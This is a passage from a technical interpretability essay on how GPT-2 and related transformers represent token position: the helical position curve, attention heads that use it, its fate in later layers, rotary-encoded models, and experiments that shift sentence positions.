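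With groups of 50, about 40% of the 30-token stretches would lie inside a single group, where the average is constant; with groups of 100, about 70% would. This could be why performance breaks down at those sizes, although nobody has tested it. One test would be to shorten the reach of the first-layer heads and see whether smaller groups then hurt performance.

Yedidia found the slope reading in heads in slightly later layers, such as L2H2 and L3H3. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.) Before masking, these heads' scores near the current position increase from earlier to later tokens. The current token would therefore score highest after masking, but the heads give a lower score to any token whose vector matches the current token's, so the previous token scores highest instead.

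The matching step depends on the words, not the helix. When the same token occurs twice in a row, the heads suppress the previous token as well and have trouble attending to it.

In both L2H2 and L3H3, the previous token gets about three times as much attention as the token at the next most favoured distance, and about twice as much as all other tokens together. Both ratios would result from a score that rises steadily by 1.1 per token, because each token would then get a third of the attention of the one after it, and the previous token would get two thirds of the total.

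Yedidia ran two further tests of where L4H11, a later head that attends almost exclusively to the previous token, gets its position information. The first stopped every fifth token from attending to the token before it in the first four layers, while leaving the position table intact. This disrupted L4H11's attention pattern. The second averaged the position-dependent part of the hidden states, rather than the original table, in groups of ten. Doing this just before L2H2 badly disturbed that head, but doing it just before L4H11 had little effect. L4H11 apparently uses position information that earlier heads have already extracted, and no longer depends on fine differences along the curve.

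### The curve in later layers

L2H2 therefore reads a different curve from the one in the position table. To isolate this curve, Yedidia fed GPT-2 small a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average hidden state, so that the remaining vectors could differ only because of position. The choice of token had almost no effect on the result.

At layer 2 these vectors also form a helix. Its three main directions span nearly the same space as those of the original table, with angles of 8, 9 and 10 degrees between the two spaces, but the two curves have different shapes within that space. A tool that used the original table to decode position from the middle of the network would therefore use the right dimensions but often give the wrong position. The later vectors also have only about a third as many entries far from zero as the original ones, which Yedidia could not explain.

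Attention can reshape a curve in this way without moving it into new dimensions. Suppose a head attends evenly to all tokens so far and passes on their average position vector in its original directions. If the positions go round a circle, their average curls inwards. Its distance from the centre is 21% of the circle's radius after one and a half turns, and 13% after two and a half. Adding this average to the original position vector gives a new curve in the same plane. Head 11 in the first layer attends almost evenly, but its value matrix may not preserve directions as the example assumes.

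Other heads rewrite position more directly. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies five heads that re-encode the current token's position, four in the second layer of GPT-2 and one in the third. It also cautions that position may be easy to decode from a head's output even if position accounts for little of the output's variance.

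Song and Zhong, in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, followed the curve through every layer on ordinary text. For text c and position t, they split the hidden state into four parts:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions, pos_t is the average at position t minus μ, ctx_c is the average for text c minus μ, and the last term is the remainder. The pos_t vectors trace a smooth, often spiral curve in most layers of GPT-2. Song and Zhong used 512-token samples, so their plots cover only the first half of the position table.

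The table below gives their results for GPT-2 on web text. Layer 0 is the input to the network. "Directions" is the estimated number of directions in the position means that stand out from noise. "Relative size" compares the strongest direction of the position means with the strongest direction of the hidden states.

| Layer | Directions | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.99 |
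| 4 | 13 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.08 |

Position remains one of the largest sources of variation until late in the network and nearly disappears at the output. On program code, it fades earlier, with a relative size of 0.81 at layer 4 and 0.49 at layer 8. Song and Zhong suggest that the last layer no longer needs position because that layer feeds directly into the prediction.

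Song and Zhong argue that residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, can't explain why the shape persists, because hidden states become about 11 times longer between layers 0 and 1 and have a cosine similarity close to zero with the input. But these measurements are of whole hidden states. A large new component unrelated to position would produce both results even if the position part kept its directions, and the small angles Yedidia found indicate that it largely did. So residual connections may explain more of the persistence than Song and Zhong allow.

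The position means have more low-frequency content than the fixed 2017 table and are more concentrated in a few directions. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies, with periods of about 114 tokens or more, account for 99.7% of the power in the means' Gram matrix, and for 99.9% when the query and key matrices are inserted into the product. Waves this slow are poorly suited to forming sharp peaks, so this result is consistent with heads that use a slope.

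It doesn't rule out sharp peaks, though. A bright line just below the diagonal would occupy only 511 of the 262,144 entries in a 512-by-512 matrix. Its scores could be more than half as large as the typical score and still contribute only about 0.1% of the power.

If the position scores are smooth and highest at the current token, nearby tokens also score highly, so a head can attend to them even without a sharp peak. Song and Zhong found that in more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position part of the score is highest at the current token for at least 80% of positions. They also found that position accounts for most of the score in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens.

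A spiral in the later layers is weaker evidence of rotation than the waves in the position table are. Song and Zhong prove that a sufficiently smooth Gram matrix consists mostly of slow waves, regardless of what makes it smooth.

### Position without a position table

Position leaves a much weaker trace in the hidden states of models with rotary encodings, which add no position vectors to them. In Song and Zhong's measurements on web text, the relative size of the position means averages 0.14 in Llama 2, which uses rotary encodings, and 0.84 in GPT-2.

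*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) relies on this trace for Pythia, a family of language models with rotary encodings. It feeds each model 32 sequences of random tokens and averages the hidden states at each of 128 positions. Because the tokens are random, any systematic difference between the averages must come from position.

Ning and colleagues plotted such averages for the middle layers of LLaMA-7B, using 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens. The first positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud. The later principal components have no clear pattern, unlike those in their plots of GPT-2.

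Averaging over earlier tokens could produce the tail without the rotary encoding. If a head attends evenly to everything so far, one new token moves its output by about a tenth at position 10 but only a thousandth at position 1,000, so early positions would be spread out and later ones would bunch together. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether the pattern comes from rotary encoding or from this averaging. But GPT-2's regular coil is already in the position embedding table before any attention.

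### Distances between repeated words

The curve may also help GPT-2 measure how far apart two copies of a word are. Three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small attend strongly to earlier copies of the current token. All the copies have the same token vector, so they differ mainly in their position vectors. Each head passes on roughly the shared token vector plus a weighted average of the copies' position vectors.

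In October 2025 Gibson proposed a way to turn two position vectors into a distance, in *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*. Over a short stretch, a smooth curve is nearly straight. If the position vector changes by about c_s per token near a reference point s, then

i − j ≈ (p_i − p_j) · c_s / |c_s|²

Two attention heads can supply the difference between the position vectors. Several reference points, which Gibson calls sentry points, are spaced evenly along the curve, and the feed-forward network has a pair of neurons for each. A pair is active only when the current position is near its sentry point. One neuron adds the reading along the curve and the other subtracts it, so subtracting one neuron's output from the other's keeps the distance and cancels the noise they share.

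The method is accurate only at short range. On a circle that turns once in 300 tokens, measuring along the tangent gives 9.9 for a true distance of 10, but only 41 for 50. The method also fails if distant parts of the curve come close together, since a sentry pair would then respond to both. Positions 300 tokens apart would coincide on a circle, but a helix also advances along its axis, which keeps them separate. A straight line would be more convenient for this task, because one direction would suffice for every position and no sentry points would be needed.

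Gibson writes that GPT-2 appears to use this mechanism, but the post presents only a toy version and no measurements. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* analyzes the actual weights and reports a simpler mechanism in neuron 1168. Through one of the duplicate-token heads, this neuron reads a direction along which position changes almost linearly across the whole table. Its activation rises by about 1 when the copies of a word are on average 100 tokens away. The first layer's query bias uses this near-linear change in a similar way.

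### When a sentence starts at another position

If the network read position only through fixed rotations, it should process a sentence the same way anywhere in the table. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, tested this by adding a constant k to the position numbers of a sentence. If k = 100, the words get the position vectors for 101, 102, 103 and so on. The distances between the words stay the same, and no extra text comes before them.

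A special marker stayed at the start position and only the later positions were shifted, because shifting every position made the results worse. In GPT-2, this keeps row 0 of the position embedding matrix in use, which preserves the attention sink.

The main test used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. A model scores a point when it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. As the shift k grew, performance fell sharply in GPT-2, OPT and the encoder-decoder model BART, but much less in RoBERTa. GPT-2 assigned more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability when there was no shift.

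Sinha and colleagues also measured how far back GPT-2's heads attend, averaged over 5,000 sentences. Shifting the positions by 100, 200 or 300 changed this distance drastically in every layer. RoBERTa's attention patterns were much more stable.

In one example, the 24-layer GPT-2 completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at the ordinary positions. When the words are shifted about ten positions later, the most likely next word becomes "the". The code for this example also puts two special markers in front of the shifted sentence, so the change in position may not be the only cause.

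These results are consistent with the geometry. Rotation pairs let the network treat all positions alike, but the query and key matrices can also extract absolute position from them.

The test also creates a conflict that probably never occurred in GPT-2's training. At position 105, an ordinary text has 105 earlier tokens, so a head that attends to the last 30 tokens would average the position vectors of roughly 76 to 105. In a shifted sentence of five words, the same head could attend only to positions 101 to 105 and the marker at the start. The position vector indicates the middle of a text, but the causal mask provides a context typical of the beginning, and later layers combine both kinds of information.

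Sinha and colleagues suggest that a similar mismatch explains the poor results of GPT-2 and OPT. RoBERTa's resilience fits this explanation, since the model has no causal mask and so no second source of position information to conflict with its position embeddings. But RoBERTa also differs from GPT-2 in its training task and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

Waves in the position table are evidently not enough to prevent the damage, since GPT-2 has strong waves at every size and still performs badly. OPT-350M, whose table is also periodic, performs better than the GPT-2 model of similar size.

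Among OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, shifting positions hurt performance more in the larger models on six question-answering and classification tasks. Including five worked examples in the prompt reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. The effect was erratic, as some prompts gave the best results at a shifted position. Sinha and colleagues think larger models may need more training data to cover enough combinations of words at every position.

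*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* reached a milder conclusion about GPT-2, finding that moderate shifts usually didn't change the model's most likely next token. The difference may be partly due to the measures used. The most likely token can stay the same while its probability changes considerably, and BLiMP scores depend on small differences in probability between nearly identical sentences.

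A fairer test of the helix would keep the context. One could start the window at different places in a long document, so that the same sentence falls at position 500 in one run and 600 in another, with at least 500 real tokens before it each time. If the predictions hardly changed, Sinha and colleagues' results would mostly reflect the missing context. If they still changed a great deal, GPT-2 would be relying on absolute position even where its position embeddings have a regular structure it could use instead.

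*SHAPE* (2021) addresses the problem during training by adding a random shift to the positions, so that a translation model cannot rely on absolute position. Sinha and colleagues note that this improved performance in tests of both interpolation and extrapolation. The method works with the fixed 2017 waves, whose geometry is already exactly translation-invariant. This suggests that a network still has something to learn about shifts even when its position table is regular.
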